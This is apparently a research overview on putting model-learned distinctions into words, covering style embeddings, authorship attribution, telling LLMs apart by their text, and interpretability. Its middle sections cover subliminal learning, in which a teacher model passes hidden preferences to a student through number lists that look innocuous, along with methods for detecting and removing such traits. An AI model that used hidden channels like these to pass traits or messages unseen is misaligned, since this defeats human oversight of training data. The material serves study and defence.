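The nine cues were independent, which is the worst case for a proposer. In real writing, cues tend to occur together. Suppose half of all texts are informal, and each cue occurs in 80% of informal texts and 20% of formal ones. Within each group, the cues are independent. A text still belongs to the cluster if it has at least five cues. The best single cue agrees with membership for 80.3% of texts, and "is informal" agrees for 98.0%. No cue is necessary or sufficient here either, but a one-word rule works well because English has a word for what the cues have in common.

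Since Douglas Biber's work in 1988, linguists have looked for such bundles by counting dozens of grammatical features in many texts, finding the ones that rise and fall together, and naming each bundle. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) follows this approach. A text with many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs, short words and verbs like "assume" and "believe" scores high on a dimension called "Involved", which indicates an informal, interactive style. A text with few past-tense verbs and few third-person pronouns is low in narrativity. These names are much easier to read than a table of percentages, and a proposer could use them in a rule.

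A weighted sum can separate groups almost perfectly without having such a name. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) counted Biber's features in statistics reports by experts, by language models, and by students writing before language models were available. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums that best separate known groups, classified 99.46% of the test reports correctly. One sum accounted for 95.6% of the variation that the method used, and it mainly separated the language models' reports from the human ones. "Written by a language model" describes that group exactly, but it identifies the source of the texts without telling a judge what to look for in them.

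### Weighted sums of neurons

A reader can find all the cues so far in the text itself. A network also forms weighted sums of its own neurons, and these can have a simple meaning even when each neuron contributes little. Suppose that nine neurons each respond to 80% of French texts and 20% of other texts, and that their errors are independent. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority vote identifies French texts with 98.0% accuracy. This is a distributed code, in which many neurons together represent one property, and the single rule "is in French" still describes what the nine neurons jointly represent.

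Conversely, a single neuron can represent a cluster that takes a long rule to describe. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and often outputs zero if the total is negative. With nine inputs of weight 1 and a constant of −4, it outputs zero for texts with up to four cues and a positive number for texts with five or more. This neuron represents the cluster that needs 126 terms, so the number of neurons involved is a poor guide to how long a description has to be.

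### Describing the styles that an authorship model finds

Writing style is the best-studied case of many weak cues inside a trained network. Authorship models turn texts into vectors, and training moves the vectors of texts by the same author closer together. Nobody specifies which features of style the model should use. Researchers have tried to describe in words what these models learned.

Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, did this with a procedure similar to the one for labelling clusters. They took 15,822 posts by 4,142 authors from five online sources, averaged the vectors of each author's posts, and clustered the averages. A language model described the style of every post, and shortening and merging these descriptions left 1,470 features, ranging from "passive voice" to "mathematical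 equations". They then gave each cluster a distribution over the features, based on how often each feature occurred in the cluster compared with the whole training set. Unlike a yes-or-no predicate, a distribution can represent a feature that is common in a cluster but not universal.

To check the clusters, Alshomary and colleagues represented each new document by its similarity to the cluster centres and used these similarities to predict which documents had the same author. The predictions correlated with those of the original model at 0.79, compared with 0.23 to 0.56 for the alternatives they tried. This is good evidence that the centres preserve much of the model's geometry. But the calculation doesn't use the clusters' verbal descriptions, so the correlation would be the same if every description were wrong.

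To test the descriptions, three annotators rated how well features applied to 40 new documents, using a scale of 1 (does not apply), 2 (applies somewhere in the text) and 3 (applies often). Features from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41 and those from the most distant cluster averaged 2.10, so even the features chosen as poor matches usually applied to some extent. This is the umbrella rule problem again, because "tone is friendly" or "style is declarative" is true of many texts.

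The features were more useful in combination. In a second test, four annotators had to pick which of three candidate documents had the same author as a query document. The explanations drew on up to 30 features per document, which ChatGPT had rewritten as one description. On the cases that the model got right, the annotators' average accuracy was about 57% without explanations and 77% with them (guessing would give 33%). When the model was wrong, the annotators were wrong too, with or without an explanation. The study was small, and Alshomary and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on the features in the explanations. They also found that the model's vectors reflected topic, though less than style, so some clusters may be grouped partly by topic.

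Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, took the opposite approach and built a style space out of sentences. GPT-3 described 10,000 Reddit posts in response to 93 prompts, producing about 1.3 million sentences such as "The author is using a casual tone". They then trained a smaller model to estimate whether any such sentence is true of a text. Their system, LISA, represents a text by these estimates for 768 of the sentences. Training can then weight the sentences so that texts by the same author end up close together, which gives a weighted sum of predicates, each written in plain English.

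LISA did about as well as earlier style models whose dimensions have no names. On a task of matching texts by style, where chance is 50%, the best weighted version of LISA scored 79%, the unweighted version scored 71%, and the best earlier model designed to ignore content scored 74%. But in a harder version of the task, where similar content competes with similar style, the same weighted version scored 2% and the earlier model 25%. Both scored far below chance because they usually matched texts by content instead of style. LISA did this more often, even though its sentences are meant to describe style.

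The sentences are only roughly accurate. Across 55 comparisons with human judgments, the average correlation was 0.342. The correlation reached 0.788 for sentiment in one set of reviews but was below 0.1 for simple language and incorrect grammar. When Patel and colleagues inspected 2,000 of the highest-scoring sentences, they found fundamental errors in 10% and misleading correlations in another 6%. For instance, "The author uses two exclamation marks" got a high score on excited texts with no exclamation marks. That dimension was evidently a sum of several signs of excitement, so its label was too specific.

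Patel and colleagues also acknowledge a limit that better labels would not remove. Forensic linguists often rely on how frequently an author uses particular words, and there are too many such features for a fixed list of 768. Most of them are also hard to describe in a sentence, because a small difference in how often two authors use the same word may be what distinguishes them.

Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, object to both approaches because a language model writes the descriptions from the text, so the descriptions may reflect what that model detects instead of what the style vector contains. They start with the descriptions instead. They combined one to ten of 1,010 style features into instructions, such as "use short, punchy words", and had language models write 1.8 million texts that followed them. They then trained a decoder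 to recover the instruction from the text's style vector alone.

A decoded instruction can therefore be tested by writing a new text from it. If the instruction is right, the new text should have a similar style vector to the original. The distance between the two vectors was smaller with the decoder than when a language model was asked to describe the text directly, by 12.9% for texts by language models and 26.1% for texts by people. But every training text was written from an instruction of at most ten features, so the decoder has only seen styles that have a short description. The results for human texts are more relevant here, and they show that the decoder improves on direct description, but not how much of a person's style the instruction leaves out.

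A style can also look different depending on which part of the space a user examines. *IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that shows authors as points on a map. Users can zoom in on a region, see which style features its authors share, and highlight the passages that show each feature. In one example, the mystery author shared a region with the predicted candidate, and their shared features included exclamations, expressions of uncertainty, direct address and quotations. Some of the posts had only one or two of these features.

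Three graduate students tried the tool and the older, fixed explanations on five tasks each, judging whether the authorship model had picked the right candidate. With each system, they were right on 13 of 15 tasks. With the tool, but not with the fixed explanations, they were less confident when the model was wrong. The style features they chose to support their answers overlapped by 38% when they used the tool and 3% when they used the fixed explanations. This overlap shows that the users found the same features convincing, and the highlighting may have drawn their attention to them. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that the model used those features.

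### Telling language models apart by their text

Language models also have recognizable styles, and we can compare a trained classifier with verbal descriptions of them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses each from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a neural network to identify which model wrote a response. It was right for 97.1% of responses not used in training, compared with 20% for guessing.

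To find out where the signal was, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
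| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice carries much of the signal, since word order hardly matters. A weighted sum of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%. Some of its strongest cues were easy to notice, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Others were differences in how often words like "the" and "of" appeared, which few readers would notice.

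Word choice can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers still did well on translations, which contain none of the original English words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in what they convey, which is plausible. But they trained a new classifier for each version, so the result doesn't show that the same cues remained. For instance, a paraphraser that treats long and short answers differently could replace one set of cues with another.

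Image captions provide clearer evidence that content matters. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, trained a classifier that identified which of three models had captioned an image 99.7% of the time. When they reduced each caption to keywords, accuracy was still 92.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Claude tended to mention lighting, Gemini the camera angle, and GPT-4o the main objects and layout. These preferences are easy to put into words, even though a given Gemini caption may not mention the camera.

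Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to describe the differences. It compared 35 pairs of responses, without knowing which model wrote which, and condensed its notes into five points per model. It described ChatGPT as detailed and descriptive, with headings and bold text, and Claude as concise and direct, with plain lists. Other language models gave similar descriptions. But nobody measured how many responses a judge could attribute correctly using these descriptions, so they can't be compared with the classifier's 97.1%.

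Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, made that kind of measurement on other pairs of models. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes axes on which they differ, such as "formal to friendly".
2. Two judge models decide for each new pair which answer is higher on each axis, giving a score of 1, 0 or −1.
3. A linear classifier uses the scores to predict which model wrote which answer.
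4. The proposer looks at the pairs that the classifier got wrong and suggests further axes.

With up to ten axes, the classifier identified the models as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Models compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% |
| News summaries | Command X with TNLG v2 | 71% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o with Llama 405B | 97% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% |

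In the chat comparison, no single axis reached 80% accuracy. Dunlap and colleagues measured how well an axis separates two models by averaging its scores, which gives a number s between −1 and 1. If one guesses at random on ties, the axis alone identifies the models with an accuracy of (1 + |s|)/2. They plot values of s between −0.4 and 0.4 for the ten chat axes, so none could exceed 70% alone. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier than its rivals' and used more bold text, and the classifier could reach 80% only by combining such differences. Its accuracy was 69% after one round of proposals, and 72% with ten axes that GPT-4o had listed without seeing the answers.

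In mathematics, Llama's tendency to divide its solutions under headings such as "Step 1" was a much more obvious cue. A rule about those headings would probably work well by itself. For captions, GPT-4V told stories about the people in the picture, while Gemini described what was visible.

For pairs of chat models, Sun and colleagues' neural classifier reached 97% to 99.9% accuracy, so the verbal axes seem to capture much, but not all, of the difference in chat. But the studies used different models and prompts, and Dunlap and colleagues' judges saw both answers side by side, which should make the task easier. Unlike "friendly", "friendlier than the other answer" also can't be applied to a single text. A direct test would apply the neural classifier and the verbal axes to the same single responses.

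### Is a rule the wrong thing to ask for?

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that no rule makes a network call one thing a cat and another a dog. This is a more radical conclusion than that style descriptions need many terms. Engineers turned to neural networks, he argues, because nobody could write down rules for tasks such as recognizing a cat. The networks learned from examples instead, much as children learn what a word means by hearing people use it. Wittgenstein held that no set of rules governs this use, because a rule has to be applied, and if applying it requires another rule, that rule requires a further one, without end.

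He supports this with an old joke in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes brings him a plucked rooster. A definition can include things that don't belong, like the rooster, or exclude things that do, like a man without legs. He thinks even a complete list of a network's weights would be as unhelpful as a map the size of the country it depicts.

The argument counts against definitions, but the labelling procedure does not require a definition. Even if no rule governs the use of "cat", the judge can still tell whether a text is about cats, so in practice it needs no further rule to interpret the label. The procedure compares the texts that the judge accepts with the texts in the cluster. A researcher can measure whether the judge and the cluster agree 95% of the time or 55%, even if neither follows a rule.

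In one of Demichelis's own examples, an image classifier had learned to label pictures as wolves when they contained snow, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The short description "contains snow" doesn't define a wolf, but it describes the pictures that the classifier grouped together and can alert users to a mistake. Demichelis accepts that partial interpretations like this are worth having, and he thinks society should insist on them where a system may discriminate against people. But he doesn't think they could ever add up to a complete and unambiguous explanation.

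A sentence can be useful in the same way for describing a style. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared texts by ChatGPT and by people in several registers and found that ChatGPT tends to use nouns rather than verbs. A reader comparing many texts can look for this tendency, and a researcher can check it by counting nouns and verbs. It doesn't define ChatGPT's style, though, because plenty of people also write noun-heavy prose.

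Such a sentence can mislead when applied to a new kind of text. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a chat message. Most of the models that had been through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI. In these chats, they were signs of a human writer. Current models had written the AI messages under instructions to sound like a private group chat, and those messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the ones students had written. One model, OLMo 2, reversed how it weighted these properties during fine-tuning, and it then judged the chats slightly better than before.

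## Distinctions for which there may be no words

A style may take many cues to describe, but each cue is something a reader can look for. In other clusters, readers and proposers find nothing to look for. It is tempting to call the property behind such a cluster "non-linguistic", but this could mean any of four things:

- English has no word for the property yet. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of Russian, which requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*). English speakers have to add an adjective.
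- English can name the property, but readers can't perceive it. "Uses 'the' 2% more often than average" is a clear description that nobody could apply by reading a page.
- People can state the property only by referring to the model, as in "more probable under this model when its instructions say that it loves owls". Anyone can understand this sentence, but applying it requires running the model.
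- No human concept could match the property, however long the description and however much training people received.

A property that English has no word for can still be described accurately, at greater length, unless there is no matching concept either. If readers can't perceive the property, a program that counts words could act as the judge. If the property refers to a model, the judge needs access to that model.

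### Number lists that carry a preference

Subliminal learning is a good test case, because it involves texts that look meaningless to people but affect a model in a specific way. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025, found that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the standard experiment:

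1. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
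5. The student answers 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of answers containing "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4%. With a different system prompt during training and testing, the share reached 97.9%. The effect varies widely between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer in any setting. Cloud and colleagues had found transfer in this model for only four animals, but more reliable transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

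In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) also transmitted animal preferences without numbers, using lists of names, colours and minerals, and summaries of news stories. With the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if the two share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem does not predict transfer between unrelated models, although later researchers have achieved some when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

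For the labelling procedure, the cluster is the lists written by the cat-loving teacher, and the contrast set is lists that the same model wrote under another prompt. "Written by a model that was told to love cats" describes the cluster exactly, but it only identifies the source of the lists, so it gives a judge nothing to look for in the text. "Written by a language model" has the same problem for the statistics reports.

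### Attempts to read the preference in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed the lists to language models, which could not infer the animal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Over many rounds, it suggested prompts that might have produced the dataset, after seeing examples from it and the scores of its earlier suggestions. It did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. One of its suggestions for the cat data was "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver".

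Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, compared direct questions with a method that uses a model's probabilities. The lists came from Olmo 3 7B Instruct. For the direct questions, Olmo and GPT-4.1 saw two candidate prompts and a list, and had to pick the prompt that produced it. For the other method, Amram used Olmo's base model, the version before post-training. He placed a short description of an owl-loving assistant before a list x and recorded how probable the base model found the list, then did the same with a train-loving assistant. The difference is

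Λ(x) = log P(x | owl description) − log P(x | train description),

and adding Λ over 30 lists gives the final score. The table shows the results as AUC, the chance that a random bundle of lists from the owl-loving teacher gets a higher owl score than a bundle from the other source. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Sources of the number lists | Base model's probabilities | Olmo, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
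|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Loves owls or has no such prompt | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

An AUC of 0.02 is as far from chance as 0.98, so Olmo must have distinguished owl lists from ordinary lists almost perfectly but attributed them to the wrong prompts. A proposer that saw labelled lists might therefore be able to describe the difference, even though it does not look like a love of owls.

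The comparison of owls with eagles shows how easy it is to underestimate what a reader perceives. It was the main example in an earlier version of the paper. Amram then corrected the direct questions to present the two candidate prompts in both orders, which brought their scores close to the base model's, and later replaced the example.

A single list carries a weak signal. For owls and trains, the base model's AUC was 0.62 on one list. If every list adds independent and roughly normally distributed evidence, the AUC for 30 lists should be about 0.95, close to the measured 0.96. On the same assumptions, a judge with access to these probabilities would have a balanced accuracy of about 59% on single lists and 89% on bundles of 30. The same rule can therefore look nearly useless or quite accurate depending on how many lists the judge sees at once.

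Hu and colleagues explain why the lists should identify the teacher's prompt. If s* is the teacher's prompt and s is any other, the model's average loss on the lists under s is

L(s) = H + D(s*, s),

where H is the unpredictability of the teacher's own answers, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions under s differ from those under s*. D is zero only if the predictions are the same, so given enough data, no other prompt fits as well. This assumes unfiltered answers sampled directly from the model's probabilities, which real experiments only approximate.

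Their method, SALVE, searches for a prompt with a low loss. It first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that, in place of the system prompt, make the lists as probable as possible. It then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt in words, and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. One result for the cat data began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

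The average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's text, so SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap. Another method, which had no readability requirement, closed 63% of the gap with strings that were gibberish to people and never named the animal. A short description in the model's vocabulary can therefore fit the data well even if people can't understand it.

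People can thus clearly state the property of the number lists by referring to the model. The lists do not show that the model has a concept humans cannot grasp, because "loves cats" is an ordinary concept. The usual procedure fails on them because its judge is given only the text. Access to the model also helped with ordinary prose. One test compared filtered advice from a model secretly instructed to wish the user harm with advice from a model without that instruction. The base model's probabilities separated the two with an AUC of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly.

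### What carries the signal

In two early explanations, particular tokens carry the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated number such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without entangled tokens in the training data. They traced it to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Masking these positions during training removed the effect.

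Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe how the signal gets from teacher to student. A steering vector is a list of numbers that one adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed two:

- the teacher vector, which is the average difference that the cat prompt makes to the original model's activations;
- the student vector, which is the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's after training, with a neutral prompt for both.

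The student vector aligned more closely with the teacher vector as training went on. When the researchers removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student vector in a trained student removed over half of the preference. The single vector explains most, but not all, of the effect.

This account also predicts which preferences transfer. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the teacher vector to the original model and measured how often it named the animal. This frequency correlated at 0.75 with how often a student named the animal after training on the lists. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the lists had an effect.

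In further experiments, Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with random vectors. The student still learned the vector, since its activations shifted in a similar direction and it became better at predicting the teacher's lists. A cluster of lists written under one random vector is therefore real and detectable, but a word for it may not mean anything. The cluster isn't a good candidate for an alien concept, because the researchers imposed the direction and nothing suggests that the model had learned to use it to represent a regularity in text.

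The link between owls and particular numbers may be almost as arbitrary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

This 2026 paper describes the teacher as a noisy, near-random mapping from an intervention, such as the owl prompt, to a set of lists. If so, there is no reason to expect the owl lists to have any connection to owls, or another model's owl lists to share their quirks. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors computed in OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. But Amram found that Qwen's base model could partly read signals in OLMo's outputs and vice versa, so some of the signal does carry over.

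Part of the signal may also lie in simple counts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven small models through their training and found that a preference for dogs transferred better as the teacher's first numbers became concentrated on fewer values. Few readers would notice this pattern in a handful of lists, although anyone could tabulate the first numbers. Experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which treats the student's task as recovering a vector from very noisy evidence.

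### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments trained the student with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns only a small correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

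Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. In the wolf experiment, students answered "wolf" 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without a system prompt. When the researchers applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect for cats and eagles remained.

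Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. But Hu and colleagues obtained a stronger effect without LoRA by training only the embedding matrix, the table of vectors that represents tokens at the model's input. This worked even on two Llama models that had shown almost no effect with LoRA. They reasoned that the teacher's trait came from a prompt, and that changing the input vectors is closer to learning a new prompt. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, but it does depend on which weights the student can change. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

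The dispute is about what the student learns, which matters less to the question of whether the lists differ. SALVE recovered the animal from lists that changed the Llama students very little, and Amram's method doesn't train a student at all. A student's failure to pick up a preference is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no trace of it.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Amram's method requires candidate descriptions, and SALVE assumes that a prompt can describe the trait. Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, which looks for the trait in the student's weights without a description of it. One teacher generates datasets for several tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each. They assume that the teacher's trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while useful skills change them by amounts that depend on the task.

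If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the matrix that records how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

When two directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing the mean change along each one by its variance. Suppose the trait contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4. The simple average points mostly towards the skill, but dividing by the variance gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 1.25.

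The researchers tested the method on ten tasks, estimating the direction from nine and applying it to the remaining one. Removing some or all of the change along û suppressed the animal preference with little loss in task performance. To find out what û represented, they then subtracted more than removal required. At roughly five to eight times the required amount, the model mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is.

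This step is less well understood than the removal. Subtracting too much should push the model in the opposite direction, but the model named the animal more often. By that point, its task performance had already dropped sharply. The tests also covered only one model, one LoRA rank and animal preferences. The same prompt created the trait in every dataset, which makes the assumption of consistency more likely to hold. Like a search for the best rule, STIFLE always returns something, even if the teacher has no hidden trait.

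### Coining new words

Another response to a missing description is to coin a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that researchers should create words for the differences. A useful word can't be too specific, like a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, or so general that it applies to everything and conveys nothing.

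They also think new words would reduce wishful interpretation. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentimentₘ", with the m for machine, would remind readers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from what they mean by "sentiment".

In one demonstration, researchers froze a language model's weights and gave it new words, training the words' embeddings on examples of preferred and rejected answers. One word controlled the length of answers and another controlled their variety. A third stood for what the model treats as a good answer, and using it in a prompt helped show what kinds of answer the model favours.

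Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. They allow that a description may exist for any concept, but they point out that it could be long and cumbersome, and that short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their case for new words therefore rests mainly on brevity and doesn't require any concept to be inexpressible.

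A coined word also doesn't solve the labelling problem by itself. If the judge is the model that learned the word's embedding, it may be able to apply the word to new texts, and a rule that uses the word could score well. But the embedding is a list of numbers, so someone reading the rule still doesn't know what the word means.

Later neologism experiments suggest one way to find out. Hu and colleagues report that Hewitt and others trained a single new embedding on varied texts that shared a trait, and that the model could then explain the new word in ordinary language. SALVE relies on the same ability. But the researchers chose the traits in these experiments, so a description was already available. The experiments show that a model can sometimes translate a learned vector into words, but they don't test whether it can do so for a distinction that nobody has described.

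### Teaching chess concepts by example

The best evidence on new concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that plays better than any person, for concepts that were new to people. Earlier work had found familiar ideas, such as king safety, in programs of this kind. Schut and colleagues taught the new concepts to four grandmasters through example positions instead of verbal definitions, and according to Hewitt and colleagues, the teaching succeeded. All four grandmasters had won a world championship title, so they were unlikely to have been learning standard material.

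These concepts evidently had no established name, but people could learn them. The grandmasters might not have been able to state a one-sentence rule before the lesson, and might still have found it hard to write one afterwards, since someone can recognize a pattern without being able to define it. In that case, well-chosen examples would be a better label than a sentence.

The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were teachable, which would have excluded any that no person could grasp. A beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned much less, so whether a concept is within human reach also depends on how much the learner already knows. Hewitt and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a related program for the board game Go, that surprised experts in 2016 and helped it beat Lee Sedol. They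 say that nobody has yet understood the general idea behind the move.

### Can people understand everything a model learns?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalize to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that a model can generalize only by capturing regularities in its training data, and that those regularities come from the structure of the world. Regular data can be compressed, and good explanations are a form of compression.

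The argument doesn't establish the conjecture, because compression isn't enough for understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note, a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They also argue that attempts to explain how networks work would be hopeless if the conjecture were false. That may be a good reason to adopt the conjecture as a working assumption, but it isn't evidence for it.

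Even if the conjecture is true, a given cluster may have no short rule, because an algorithm that people can understand could still take a book to explain. The conjecture also concerns what a network learns in order to generalize, but an owl-loving teacher's choice of numbers seems to be a side effect of its weights. Someone could fully understand how subliminal learning works and still fail to recognize an owl list by reading it.

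The opposing view is that some of what models learn has no human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues defend this as a possibility worth investigating. They separate whether people can interpret a representation from what geometric form it has and whether different models share it. Two independently trained models could learn the same distinction even if people had no concept for it, so agreement between models isn't a sign that a description exists.

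Pierucci and colleagues propose first locating a representation, by determining which inputs activate it and what changing it does, and then asking what it means. STIFLE follows this order, finding a direction in the weights before anyone knows what it represents. In its tests, the direction turned out to represent a preference for an animal. Pierucci and colleagues' proposal is a research programme, and neither subliminal learning nor AlphaZero provides a confirmed case of a distinction that people have no words for. People have words for the animal preferences, and grandmasters learned the AlphaZero chess concepts that Schut and colleagues taught them.

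Confirming that a distinction has no words would be difficult, because someone could always find a description later. Researchers could train people on labelled examples and check whether they learn to classify new ones. One person who learned the concept would be enough to refute the claim, but a negative result would be ambiguous. For example, people trained on single number lists would probably stay near chance, even though the preference behind the lists is easy to describe. Researchers would also have to show that people still could not work out what the model was distinguishing when given better instruments, such as the model's probabilities.

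### Activations rebuilt from text

Some recent methods try to measure how much of a model's internal activity words can capture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identify patterns of activity that make particular words more probable later in the model's output, and call this set of patterns J-space. Pierucci and colleagues describe J-space as covering only a specific part of what happens inside the model. Activity outside J-space lacks this kind of influence on which words the model is likely to produce, but researchers may still have words to describe it.

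Natural Language Autoencoders, also from 2026, takes a more direct approach. One part of the system turns an activation vector into a text description, and another part tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description preserved.

Words may still exist for whatever the system fails to rebuild. The part that writes the descriptions may have missed something, or the part that reads them may have used them badly. The description may also be too short. The 2,880 entries of a gpt-oss-20b activation vector take up 46,080 bits at 16 bits each, while a description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 1,560 bits. It could not specify every such vector exactly, even if English had a word for everything that the vector represents. Some of the missing detail may also be noise that the model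 never uses.

A longer text could solve this by listing all 2,880 entries in digits, which would allow perfect reconstruction but explain nothing.

Good reconstruction from a fluent description can be misleading too. The two parts of the system might come to rely on details that carry no meaning for people, such as the choice between synonyms or the order of the sentences. Subliminal learning shows that text can carry such information without readers noticing. Another model can paraphrase the description before the reconstruction to test for this. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning but the rebuilt vector becomes much less accurate, part of the information was in the wording, and a person reading the description would have missed it.

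## Longer descriptions as a remedy

When no short sentence fits a cluster, researchers can allow longer descriptions. They have tried logical formulas, a notation modelled on the search patterns programmers use, and lists of several sentences. These can describe clusters that one short sentence can't, but they also offer more ways to fit a cluster by luck. If the score rises when the rule is lengthened, that is therefore only weak evidence that the longer rule is right.

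### Searching every formula

Mu and Andreas's beam search keeps only the best few formulas at each step, so a low score could mean that the search missed a good one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rule this out for vision models with an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU.

Checking every formula would take too long. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT) and three concepts per formula, there are about 15 billion formulas. At 0.005 seconds each, which La Rosa and Gilpin call optimistic, that comes to about two and a half years per neuron. Their algorithm saves most of this time by using simple counts to calculate the lowest and highest IoU a formula could have.

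Suppose that a neuron is active on 100 pixels. "Table" covers 30 of them and 40 inactive pixels, while "sink" covers 25 of them and 50 inactive pixels. Nobody has checked how far the two concepts overlap. "Table or sink" must then cover between 30 and 55 active pixels and between 50 and 90 inactive ones, so

lowest IoU = 30 / (100 + 90) = 0.16 and highest IoU = 55 / (100 + 50) = 0.37.

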